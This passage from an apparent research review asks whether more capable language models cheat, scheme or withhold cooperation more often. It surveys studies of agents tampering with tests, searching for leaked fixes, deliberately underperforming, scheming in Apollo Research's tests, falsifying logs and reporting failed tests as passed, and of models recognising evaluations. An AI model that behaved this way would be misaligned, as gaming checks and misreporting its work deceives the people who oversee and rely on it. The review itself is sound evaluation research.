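This helps explain why Zhong and colleagues found less cheating on harder tasks. In the puzzles, adding a disk makes an honest win less likely but does not make the file harder to open. In the impossible coding tasks, an honest pass is already impossible, so a more complicated program can only make cheating harder. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also reports lower rates of cheating on a harder set of programming problems, and attributes this to the difficulty of cheating successfully. During training, its models began to cheat when their honest performance stopped improving or fell.

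The solve-or-cheat model can include this with a third factor:

observed cheating = (1 − chance of solving) × chance of trying to cheat × chance that cheating succeeds

Suppose two systems try to cheat on 20% of the tasks they can't solve. The weaker one solves 40% of solvable tasks and succeeds at 30% of its attempts to cheat, while the stronger one solves 80% and succeeds at 90%. If a study counts only successful cheating, both systems cheat on 3.6% of solvable tasks. On impossible tasks, the rates are 6% for the weaker system and 18% for the stronger one, which makes the stronger system look three times as dishonest even though both are equally inclined to cheat. Using impossible tasks therefore removes the effect of more capable systems needing to cheat less often, but not the effect of their being better at it.

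Roth and colleagues also ranked 12 models across 21 games. The correlation between how often a model cheated and how often it won without cheating, calculated from their averages, is about 0.33, but it falls to about 0.08 without Gemma 4 31B, which won least often. These results show little sign of a general relationship between capability and cheating. The win rate is also an imperfect measure of capability because it leaves out the games in which a model cheated, which may have been the hardest.

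### Newer tests of coding agents

In Prasad, Anto and colleagues' *BAITBENCH* (2026), agents build statistical models from data. Each task contains a shortcut that raises the score on a public test but fails on new data. Judges reviewed the runs of seven agents, and 57.1% of their verdicts were that the agent had hacked the reward. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated more than the smaller Sonnet 4.6 (76.1% against 69.4%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated slightly less than Gemini 3 Flash (62.2% against 65.3%), but either difference could be due to chance.

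Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate, at 20.8%, but much of this apparent honesty came from runs in which it barely attempted the task. It recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs, and its rate in the other 79 was 46.8%.

The cheating rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000. This fits the solve-or-cheat model if more data makes honest work easier, as Prasad and colleagues suggest, though one of the three tasks did not follow the pattern. The results from the task with random labels fit the model less well. No honest method could do better than guessing on that task, yet the judges found cheating in only 16.3% of cases, compared with 72.5% and 82.5% in the other two tasks, where honest progress was possible. The shortcut may have been harder to use in the random-label task, and the judges did not count looking at the test answers as cheating unless the final solution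 relied on them. Cheating evidently can depend more on how easy the shortcut is than on whether the task has an honest solution.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) counts attempts to cheat whether or not they succeed, so it is less likely to miss models that are inclined to cheat but lack the skill. Gui gave nine models 20 repair tasks from large open-source projects, after removing the published fixes from the environment. Nearly every model searched for a fix instead of writing one, and more models tended to try this on harder tasks. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which almost never tried.

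Gui inferred a task's difficulty from how much the results varied between repeated runs. This identifies tasks that models solve only sometimes, but it can't distinguish tasks they always fail from tasks they always solve, because the results don't vary in either case. The study does not rank the models, and its tasks are all difficult, so it can't show how reward hacking changes with capability. Claude's result is also limited to the opportunities it had to cheat. *CheatBench* (2026) notes about its own scores that an agent that ignores the opportunities in one test may still cheat when it has others.

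### Training and the response to failure

Outside researchers can't retrain commercial coding models the way Pan and colleagues retrained their simple agents, but they can compare open models before and after a given stage of training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four such pairs, in which the second model had received further reinforcement learning for reasoning. The paper uses eight settings. Five involve no coding, and some of the eight were designed so that cheating would take little skill.

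The model with more reasoning training cheated more in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase may come from greater skill, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) also compared sibling models and, according to Zhao and colleagues, found that reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%.

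Changing the reasoning effort of an already trained model had a weaker effect than reasoning training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found more cheating at high effort than at low effort in all six models they tested, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. With reasoning turned off, the two Claude models cheated at least as often as they did at high effort. A study that uses reasoning training to measure capability could therefore find a much larger effect than one that uses reasoning effort.

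A model's tendency to cheat can also change while its ability stays about the same. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity in language models that grows stronger as failures accumulate. They found it by comparing stories in which everyday tasks go well with stories in which they go badly, none of which involved cheating. In Qwen3.6-27B, the pattern grew stronger over the ten turns before the model cheated on an impossible coding task.

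The researchers then weakened or strengthened the pattern directly. Weakening it lowered the cheating rate from 97% to 39% on one impossible task, and strengthening it raised the rate from 41% to 87% on another. The model's general abilities stayed about the same, and it still identified the tests as impossible to satisfy. It kept trying honest fixes for longer when the pattern was weakened. When the researchers weakened the pattern further, the cheating stopped, but only because the model began to report failed tests as passed.

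These experiments support the idea that failure leads to cheating, at least in Qwen, but most of Qwen's honest runs also reached the level of activity at which other runs cheated. In GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern was as strong in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated. Two models can therefore fail equally often and show similar internal signs of failure, but still differ in whether they cheat.

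## Separating inability from unwillingness

As in the solve-or-cheat model, a behavior rate is roughly the chance that a model can do something multiplied by the chance that it does so when it can. Different combinations of the two can therefore produce the same rate. For example, an agent that finds half the files its colleagues ask for and sends every one it finds will share 50% of them, and so will an agent that finds every file but sends only half.

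A model can look honest because it is too weak to deceive, or selfish because it is too weak to help. If two models have the same propensities, the more capable one will therefore tend to look both more deceptive and more cooperative.

One measurement can't determine both ability and willingness, so a researcher needs a second measurement in which only one of them has changed. In the example, a better search tool should improve only the first agent's results, and paying for each file sent should improve only the second's. It is hard to find a change that affects only ability or only willingness.

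### Sharing information at no cost

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut tried to separate inability from unwillingness in a setting where agents lose nothing by helping. Ten copies of one language model play colleagues who need information from one another. At the start, 100 pieces of information are divided among the agents. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four particular pieces. In each of 20 rounds, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it likes. A public directory lists who holds what.

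An agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy, so it loses nothing. It also gains nothing, because only the agent that submits a task earns the revenue. But the prompt tells every agent to maximize the group's total revenue, so an agent that follows its instructions should answer every request.

The best policy is to ask every holder for every missing piece, answer all requests, and submit each task as soon as possible. A task then takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A program that followed this policy averaged 204. The eight language models reached between 6% and 79% of that maximum.

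As their capability proxy, Yadav and colleagues used each model's Chatbot Arena rating. Its correlation with group performance was 0.16, and they conclude that capability does not predict cooperation. Eight models are too few to support that conclusion. The usual way to find a 95% interval for a correlation r among n models is to convert it to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), which has a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)

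The value of z is 0.161 with a standard error of 0.447, so its interval runs from −0.715 to 1.038, which converts to a correlation between −0.61 and 0.78. More capable models could be much less cooperative, much more cooperative or neither. With eight models, only a correlation beyond about ±0.71 would be statistically significant. Each model completed five runs, which makes its own average more precise but does not increase the number of models. Narrowing the interval to about 0.2 on either side would take roughly 100 models.

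In the most striking comparison, o3 reached 17% of the maximum, while the less capable o3-mini reached 50%. To find out why models fell short, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, software requested every missing piece from its listed holders in each round, while the model decided what to send and when to submit. They interpret a low score here as a failure to cooperate. In the other condition, software answered every request truthfully, while the model decided what to ask for and when to submit. They interpret a low score there as a lack of competence.

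| Model | No automation | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did well whether or not software answered the requests. The two OpenAI models did well only when software answered them, so the paper concludes that these models were competent but withheld information.

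### What else automation changed

If the two conditions measured two stable traits, models with similar scores in both should also perform similarly without automation. o3 and o3-mini scored within three percentage points of each other in both conditions, but without automation o3-mini completed three times as many tasks as o3.

A rough check is to multiply each model's two scores and compare the product with its performance without automation. The product is within 10 points of that performance for six of the eight models, including o3 (14% predicted, 17% actual). It is much too low for o3-mini (16% predicted, 50% actual) and GPT-5-mini (18% predicted, 39% actual). These are also the two models that did much worse with automated requests than when they made their own.

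Reluctance to share does not easily explain that decline, so the automation must have changed something else. If o3-mini were simply unwilling to send information, automating the requests should have left its performance about the same.

One possibility is overload. The software repeats its requests every round until the agent has the pieces, so a group that falls behind receives more and more messages. For o3-mini, messages per completed task rose from 4.4 to 23.3. Multiplying by the number of completed tasks suggests that the total rose from about 450 messages per run to about 820. The share of requests that o3-mini answered fell from 95% to 77%.

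The share of completable tasks that o3-mini submitted also fell, from 95% to 61%. An agent that holds all four pieces but does not submit the task loses revenue for itself as well as for the group. This is not a failure to share, so the condition measures more than cooperation. The exact size of both declines is uncertain because an appendix gives lower figures (71% and 51%) for what appear to be the same runs without automation.

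Overload can't be a problem for every weak model. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 30% on its own and 86% with automated requests, perhaps because it answered quickly enough to avoid a backlog. Automation also removes the chance to offer something in return for a piece, so a model that mainly helps agents who help it might respond less to automated requests than to ordinary ones.

The agents' private notes suggest that o3 and o3-mini failed for different reasons. Yadav and colleagues required each agent to explain its strategy every round, then searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage. They appeared in 39.3% of o3's notes and 0.1% of o3-mini's. The o3-mini notes came from runs that averaged 27 completed tasks, compared with 103 without automation, so o3-mini rarely wrote about withholding even when it did badly. A search for phrases can miss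 reluctance that a model expresses in other words or not at all, but a gap this large is hard to explain if both models failed to cooperate for the same reason.

The best evidence that o3 was unwilling comes from a change in incentives. When agents earned a bonus of 10% of a task's value for each piece they sent, groups of o3 agents completed 100 tasks instead of 34, so o3 must have been able to do much better all along. The same bonus raised o3-mini's output by only 20%. The bonus may have worked partly as a reminder, since spelling out the best policy without a bonus raised o3's output by 83%.

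A cleaner test would place one copy of a model among nine scripted partners that follow the best policy. Every model would receive the same requests at the same pace, so its response rate could not be affected by a backlog its own copies created or by correlated choices among them. Researchers could then offer the bonus to see how much of any shortfall came from unwillingness.

### Scheming in newer and older models

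Apollo Research had a similar problem in June 2025, when it compared newer models with older ones (Claude Sonnet 3.6, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1) on scheming tests it had published six months earlier. It describes the newer models as more capable but does not rank them by a capability score, so its capability proxy is in effect the release date.

The prompts differed in how strongly they emphasized a goal. In the strong-goal condition, the prompt gave the model a goal and said that nothing else mattered, while the weak-goal prompt gave only the goal. One test, which checked whether models deliberately underperform, also had a version with no goal.

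Newer models schemed more often on average with both strong and weak goals. But several newer models schemed significantly more on some tasks and significantly less on others, so the average depends on which tasks the researchers include.

It is also unclear whether the average reflects greater ability or greater willingness. Apollo Research originally intended the strong-goal condition as a test of capability, because it expected a forceful instruction to override a model's own inclinations. It now thinks its tests measure a mix of ability and willingness. Any scheming at all shows that a model is capable of it, but a model that schemes in 70% of runs is not necessarily more capable of scheming than one that does so in 30%. The second model may recognize just as often that scheming would work but be less willing to do it.

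Apollo Research considers only the version without a goal to be a clean measure of propensity. Even in that version, a rate of zero could mean that the model is unwilling to underperform deliberately or that it is unable to. To do so, it has to detect that a high score would have consequences it might act to avoid, and it has to be able to answer correctly the questions it gets wrong on purpose.

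In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) tried to separate ability from willingness by varying how much help a model received. They wrote 400 simulated tasks designed to be solvable honestly, and tested five models with and without a long-term goal and hints about how to pursue it. They treated scheming without a goal or hints as a sign of propensity, and scheming with them as a sign of capability. Adding a goal sharply increased scheming in all five models. The Qwen models then came close to their maximum rate with light hints, while o1 and o4-mini needed detailed ones.

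This could mean that o1 and o4-mini were less able to find a way to scheme. But a detailed hint also resembles an instruction, so it may have made them more willing to scheme. The rates are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary set of tasks, because Ruan and colleagues kept a task only if at least one of four models had schemed in it.

### Release dates and checkpoints

Release date is a convenient proxy for capability because it is public and a company's newer models are usually more capable than its older ones. But it also tracks everything else the company changed between models, including safety training, reasoning training and training text. For models trained after December 2024, that text may even include descriptions of Apollo Research's tests.

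The tests can change over time too. Newer models noticed implausible dates and file sizes in the simulated computer systems, so Apollo Research had to make these details more believable. It reran o1 on the revised tests for comparison. If it did not also rerun the other older models, some of the difference between generations could come from the revisions.

Comparing checkpoints, which are versions of one model saved during training, avoids many of these problems. Apollo Research tested an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 and the released version on seven tasks. With a weak goal or none, the released version schemed about half as often as the early checkpoint, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. With a strong goal, it schemed less on four tasks and more on three, with no significant change overall.

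Both checkpoints presumably have the same number of parameters. If the later training had mainly made the model less able to scheme, its scheming rate should also have fallen when the prompt gave it a strong goal. The results fit better with a change in how the model behaves when the prompt pushes it less. However, Apollo Research did not compare the checkpoints' general abilities and does not know what training took place between them.

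This halving shows that training within one model can change scheming substantially. It is consistent with the rise across generations, since the released Opus 4 still schemed more than every Sonnet model in the comparison.

### When a model recognizes the test

A newer model may also be better at recognizing that it is in a test. Recognition could make it behave better, because it expects someone to grade its behavior, or worse, because it thinks its actions have no real consequences. If a model recognizes the test in a share q of runs, then

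measured rate = q × rate when it recognizes the test + (1 − q) × rate when it does not

Suppose two models each misbehave in 10% of the runs where they recognize that they are being tested and in 30% of the others. The older model recognizes the test in 10% of runs and the newer one in 60%. The older model's measured rate of misbehavior is then 28% and the newer one's is 18%, although both would misbehave 30% of the time in ordinary use if they never mistook it for a test. If they instead misbehaved in 30% of the runs where they recognized the test and in 10% of the others, the measured rates would be 12% for the older model and 22% for the newer one, and the newer model would look worse.

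The evidence that recognizing a test changes a model's behavior is mixed. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which removing remarks about being tested from a model's written reasoning increased covert misbehavior, and inserting such remarks reduced it. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues (2026) found at most small effects from similar edits in open reasoning models. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) instead altered the internal activity associated with recognizing a test, and the size and direction of the effect differed between models.

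Even a strong effect changes the average little if it occurs in few runs. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) cites a study by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, in which models wrote that they might be being tested in about 3% to 6% of runs. In those runs, they refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often. At the top of both ranges, this would raise the overall refusal rate by only about 1 percentage point (0.06 × 18). The effect could be larger if models often recognize tests without writing it down.

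Apollo Research found that models recognized in their reasoning that they were being tested, and acted on it, in fewer than 1% of runs. Stated recognition of the test therefore can't explain much of the average rise in scheming, at least in the models whose reasoning Apollo could read. OpenAI did not make its models' reasoning available.

Telling a model that it is in a test may also affect its behavior for reasons unrelated to testing. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 open models harmful requests, and on average the models complied with 18.0% of them. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it added that the situation was real. Both additions may simply have made the models more cautious.

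### Does recognition grow with size or capability?

Studies of recognition usually report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary, Su and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They report that recognition of evaluations increases with model size according to a power law. However, they excluded the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, because of concerns that these models had seen benchmark questions during training. They also used the layer of each model where the classifier performed best. Larger models usually have more layers to choose from, which could produce a slight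 upward trend by chance.

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used the same kind of classifier on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5, and found that AUROC did not rise steadily with model size. In Gemma 2, it fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.660 at 9 billion and 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it rose, fell and partly recovered. Two checks showed no sign that the models had memorized the test questions.

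A classifier may also detect information that the model does not use. The highest AUROC in Manek's study, 0.873, came from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. When Manek asked that model directly whether prompts came from a test, it did no better than guessing, and 40% of its answers were unusable.

Nayan and colleagues asked 37 open models to classify conversations. AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for every tenfold increase in parameters, while instruction tuning raised it by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. At that rate, a model would have to be more than 100 times larger to match the largest gain from instruction tuning. Turning on reasoning made no reliable difference.

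Much of this recognition depended on format. Nayan and colleagues also used a set of prompts in which a benchmark-style format no longer indicated that a prompt came from a test. On this set, the AUROC of the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model dropped from 0.676 to 0.508.

Larger models may rely less on formatting and artificial-looking details to recognize a test. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, classified the reasons that models gave for their answers. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons concerned these details. Near 12 billion, the share was about 60%, and most of the other reasons concerned the purpose of the prompt or memories of known benchmarks. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. But if this pattern is right, making a test look more natural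 would fool small models more than large ones, which could change a comparison of sizes.

Among commercial models, the newest ones recognize tests best. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of test and ordinary transcripts and asked which were which. AUROC rose from the oldest to the newest model at all three companies:

| Developer | Oldest model | Newest model |
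|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |

As in other comparisons by release date, these differences may reflect more than the models' age. Anthropic's oldest model in the comparison, for example, is a Haiku, from its cheapest tier, and its newest is an Opus. The wording of the questions also matters, since questions chosen for one model lowered the AUROC of others by up to 0.08, more than the gap between OpenAI's models. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing questions separately for each model.

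The distinction between capability and propensity also applies to recognizing tests. Asking a model whether a transcript comes from a test measures whether it can tell, but not how often it considers the question without being asked or whether it acts on the answer.

Checkpoint comparisons show that a model's tendency to reason about being tested or overseen can change a great deal while its size stays the same. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. The share of runs on alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The broader category of all reasoning about grading or oversight also grew, even in a test where total reasoning length stayed about the same. In another test, this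 reasoning became more common with no net change in misaligned actions.

The later training that produced the released o3 had opposite effects in two tests:

| Test | Reasoning about grading or oversight | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberate underperformance, no goal | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

Misaligned actions and reasoning about oversight fell together in one test and rose together in the other. If recognition simply made models behave better, the two should have moved in opposite directions. OpenAI is still investigating whether the model in the first test stopped reasoning about oversight or only stopped writing about it.

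Bharadwaj and Kirk followed the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 through each stage of training. At the end of pretraining, it mentioned a possible test in only about 1.2% of its reasoning texts. The rate was much higher during training on example answers, fell sharply after training on preferred answers, and then rose by about half during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 had written the example answers, and it mentioned a possible test in 21% of a sample written for safety prompts. OLMo may therefore have learned much of this behavior by imitating DeepSeek-R1, as student models do in distillation.

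The training stage that increases recognition may also differ between companies. Hobbhahn attributes the increase mostly to alignment training in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and to capability training in the OpenAI model. A correlation between release date and recognition could come from either kind of training.

The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.6 recognized a test and adjusted its behavior 60% of the time, compared with 39% for GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers attributed DeepSeek's low rate to weaker reasoning. They may be right, but the three models come from different companies, and their training data could explain the gap just as well.

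A researcher could correct for test recognition by comparing runs in which a model mentions the test with runs in which it does not. But the prompts that make models suspicious are often ones they would refuse anyway. Bharadwaj and Kirk avoided this problem by comparing runs of the same question. The effect of recognition on refusals still varied widely between checkpoints, so a correction estimated on one model may be wrong for its successor.

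## Testing whether a finding survives another capability proxy

Studies that disagree about whether more capable AI behaves worse usually differ in their models, tasks and definitions of misbehavior as well as their capability proxies, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the disagreement. A more direct test would change only the proxy and keep the same models and behavior data. Ren and colleagues nearly did this when they compared safety scores with both a combined benchmark score and training compute, but five of their models had no compute estimate.

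### A procedure

The test could have five steps:

1. State the causal claim. "More capable models cheat more" is too vague to test. A more precise version would be that if a developer kept training a model until it could solve twice as many programming problems, and then gave it the same post-training, it would tamper with tests more often when it can't solve a problem.
2. Fix the behavior measure before looking at any trend. The tasks, prompts, graders and definition of misbehavior should stay the same throughout. The capability scores should come from separate tasks, where a model can't do better by misbehaving.
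3. Repeat the analysis with several proxies on exactly the same models. If a model lacks a value for one proxy, leave it out of every comparison.
4. Calculate the trend across all the models, and also within each model family.
5. Report every result, including any change of sign.

Slopes for different proxies have different units, such as points of misbehavior per benchmark point or per tenfold increase in compute. To compare them, a researcher can pick two of the models and calculate the difference in misbehavior that each slope predicts between them.

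Testing several proxies gives a researcher more chances to find a trend by chance. Four proxies, three definitions of misbehavior and two ways of handling model families make 24 analyses. If no trend were real and the analyses were independent, the chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95^24, or about 71%. Analyses of the same models overlap, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

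*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) carries out part of this procedure. Twelve models ran competing vending machine businesses, and the capability proxy was the profit each model made when it ran a business alone. This profit had a rank correlation of −0.07 with misaligned communication. A separate analysis of whether stronger agents target weaker ones gave an odds ratio of 1.04, where 1 means no difference, and adjusting for model family changed it only to 1.05. However, all of these analyses rank capability by the same kind of profit. With only twelve models, the approximate 95% interval for the rank correlation also runs from −0.62 to 0.52, so a large effect in either direction is still possible.

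### An example with two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, have each released three models:

| Model | Training compute | Benchmark score | Misbehavior rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10^23 | 40 | 30% |
| A2 | 10^24 | 50 | 25% |
| A3 | 10^25 | 60 | 20% |
| B1 | 10^23 | 60 | 60% |
| B2 | 10^24 | 70 | 55% |
| B3 | 10^25 | 80 | 50% |

Within each developer, misbehavior falls by 0.5 percentage points for every extra benchmark point. But a straight line fitted to all six models rises by 0.7 percentage points per benchmark point. This slope is calculated from each model's differences from the average score (60) and the average misbehavior rate (40%). The products of the two differences add up to 700, the squared score differences add up to 1,000, and 700 / 1,000 = 0.7.

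The pooled slope mixes two comparisons. A's models average a score of 50 and a misbehavior rate of 25%, and B's average 70 and 55%, so between developers misbehavior rises by 1.5 points per benchmark point. Differences between developers make up 60% of the variance in scores, and differences within developers make up the other 40%:

pooled slope = 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.7

This is another case of Simpson's paradox. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) derives the exact condition for such a reversal, which depends on how much of the variance lies between groups. In one of its examples, the correlation is +0.63 within groups and −0.60 overall, because about 75% of each variable's variance lies between groups.

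The reversal disappears when training compute is the proxy. Both developers used the same three amounts of compute, and the average misbehavior rate is 45% at the lowest, 40% at the middle and 35% at the highest. So misbehavior in the same models falls by 5 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. The two proxies give different results because B's models score 20 points higher than A's at equal compute, so the researcher has to find out where that lead comes from.

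### What the developer difference may stand for

A3 and B1 both score 60, but A3 misbehaves in 20% of cases and B1 in 60%. The benchmark score can't explain this 40-point gap. It may come from B's training text, its safety training, the software around its models, or a skill the benchmark does not measure.

Developers differ in which skills their models have. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* removes the dominant dimension from the results of 39 benchmarks and finds that the remainder is largely a pattern typical of Claude models. If a form of misbehavior depends on the skills in that pattern, a study could mistake the effect of those skills for a difference in Anthropic's safety training.

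The usual adjustment gives each developer its own baseline and estimates one slope for all developers, which is −0.5 here. This assumes that whatever distinguishes a developer stays constant across its models, which is often false. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) measured how closely Qwen models match people's behavior in experiments. The gap on this measure between base and instruction-tuned versions grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, in standardized effect size. A single baseline for Qwen would miss this change in the effect of post-training.

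Adjusting for the developer can also remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. Suppose developer B's models misbehave more because B trained them with reinforcement learning on long programming tasks, which was possible only because the models were already capable enough to learn from them. A researcher who wants to know how capability affects behavior when training stays the same should adjust for this difference. But if the question is what happens as developers build more capable models, adjusting would leave out the effect of this training, which is one of the ways capability leads to misbehavior.

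Thresholds cause a similar problem. If models can commit a certain fraud only above a score of 65, and only B has models above that score, the adjustment will attribute much of the increase to B instead of to capability.

A trend can also shrink after adjustment because the capability scores are noisy. Models in one family may differ by only a few points, so random errors in their scores flatten the trend within families more than the trend across families.

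### Training for the test task

B's lead at equal compute may partly come from training on the test task. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) uses this term for any training that draws on knowledge of how people will evaluate the model. It differs from training on leaked test questions. A developer might, for example, add question-and-answer exercises to the pretraining text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more systematic method, which selects pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark examples.

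Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The gap fell to about half a point on both benchmarks.

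The researchers also reproduced the original gap by fine-tuning only the older models on the task data. The fine-tuned models led their original versions by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. When they then fine-tuned both groups, the lead fell to 0.6 points.

Another experiment suggests that leaked questions are not the main explanation. ARC and HellaSwag usually score a model by which answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. Newer models had almost no advantage in that format, but they scored 11 to 12 points higher when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice. A study that uses MMLU as its capability proxy, as Zhao and colleagues did for reward hacking, may therefore be partly measuring how much practice models have had with multiple-choice questions.

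Outside researchers usually can't check a model's training data to correct for such practice. *Position* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that outsiders have no access to this data and that most developers publish no figures on its overlap with test data. Equal preparation avoids this problem because it doesn't require knowing how much practice each model already had. But it assumes that further practice helps little after a certain point, so that models with different amounts of earlier practice end up equally prepared.

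Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement between two benchmarks with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after equal preparation, so two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of model pairs on average, up from 76%. Without preparation, benchmarks disagreed strongly even when ranking models from one family. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that, under mild conditions, tuning every model before testing leads to a stable outcome in which the ranking reflects underlying quality, while current benchmarks offer developers no stable strategy.

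In the example with two developers, equal preparation might eliminate B's lead. Each developer's models would then score 40, 50 and 60, and the pooled slope would change from +0.7 to −0.5. If B kept its lead, its models would be more capable at equal compute, and the pooled slope would stay positive.

Because fine-tuning can change a model's behavior as well as its score, researchers should measure capability on a fine-tuned copy and misbehavior on the original. But the copy's score shows what the model can do after fine-tuning, which the original may not be able to do. For misbehavior that requires an unfamiliar skill, the original's score may be the better proxy.

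Preparing every model equally for a test can also remove part of a real effect. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that a model trained on more data may see more test-like material. Some of the gain from extra compute then comes from practice on that material, and the adjusted trend excludes that part of the gain.

### When compute and benchmark scores disagree

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, explain why compute and benchmark scores can agree within families but not across them. Their method, an observational scaling law, finds trends in existing models instead of training new ones. It assumes that

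capability ≈ θ × log(compute) + ν

where each model family has its own θ and ν. These numbers describe how efficiently a family turns compute into capability.

The researchers collected benchmark results for 77 base models from 21 families. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in these results, and the first three for about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit). Many families have only three to five sizes, which makes a high R² easier to reach.

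Replacing compute with a combined benchmark score is a weak test within one model family, because the two proxies are almost interchangeable there. Across families, they can differ a great deal. The method shows this difference by calculating how much compute a reference family would need to match a given model. In the example, B1 took 10^23 operations to train but scores 60, which family A's models reach only at 10^25, so B1's A-equivalent compute is 100 times its actual compute.

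To test their method, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto fitted curves to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama-2-7B and used them to predict how 30 larger models would perform on several tasks. Predictions from the principal components were much more accurate than predictions from compute. The components also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from weaker models' results. The researchers published their formulas in May 2024, and the predictions later held for newer models such as Llama 3.1 405B. Publishing the analysis beforehand would also help in studies of misbehavior, where a researcher could otherwise choose the proxy that gives the most striking result.

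These successes concern capability, and a model's propensity to misbehave may not follow such a curve.

### Models with common ancestors

Open models are often built from other open models. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) identified the base model of 3,360 of the 4,576 models on a public leaderboard. Qwen2.5-14B alone had 332 descendants, which all inherited its pretraining and so may share any weakness or habit that began there. Counting them as 332 independent observations would make a trend look far more certain than it is.

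Jin and colleagues treat the base model as a common cause of all its descendants' capabilities. They ran a separate principal component analysis on the descendants of each of the eight most common base models. The components were nearly the same for five base models but different for Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B. A causal model with three skills fitted four of those five groups well. A combined score from the whole leaderboard may therefore represent some groups of models better than others.

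Related models also tend to behave alike. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared the one-word answers of 105 models. Of the 93 models with at least one relative in the sample, 56 had a relative as their closest match, compared with about 43 expected from the models' general tendencies alone.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found that small language models internally arrange categories of true and false statements in similar ways, even across model families. Agreement averaged 0.861 within families and 0.786 across them. Different developers train on much of the same web text, which may explain some of this similarity.

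A standard formula shows how much information related models provide. If n models come in families of m, and ρ is the correlation between relatives, an average over them is about as precise as an average over

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

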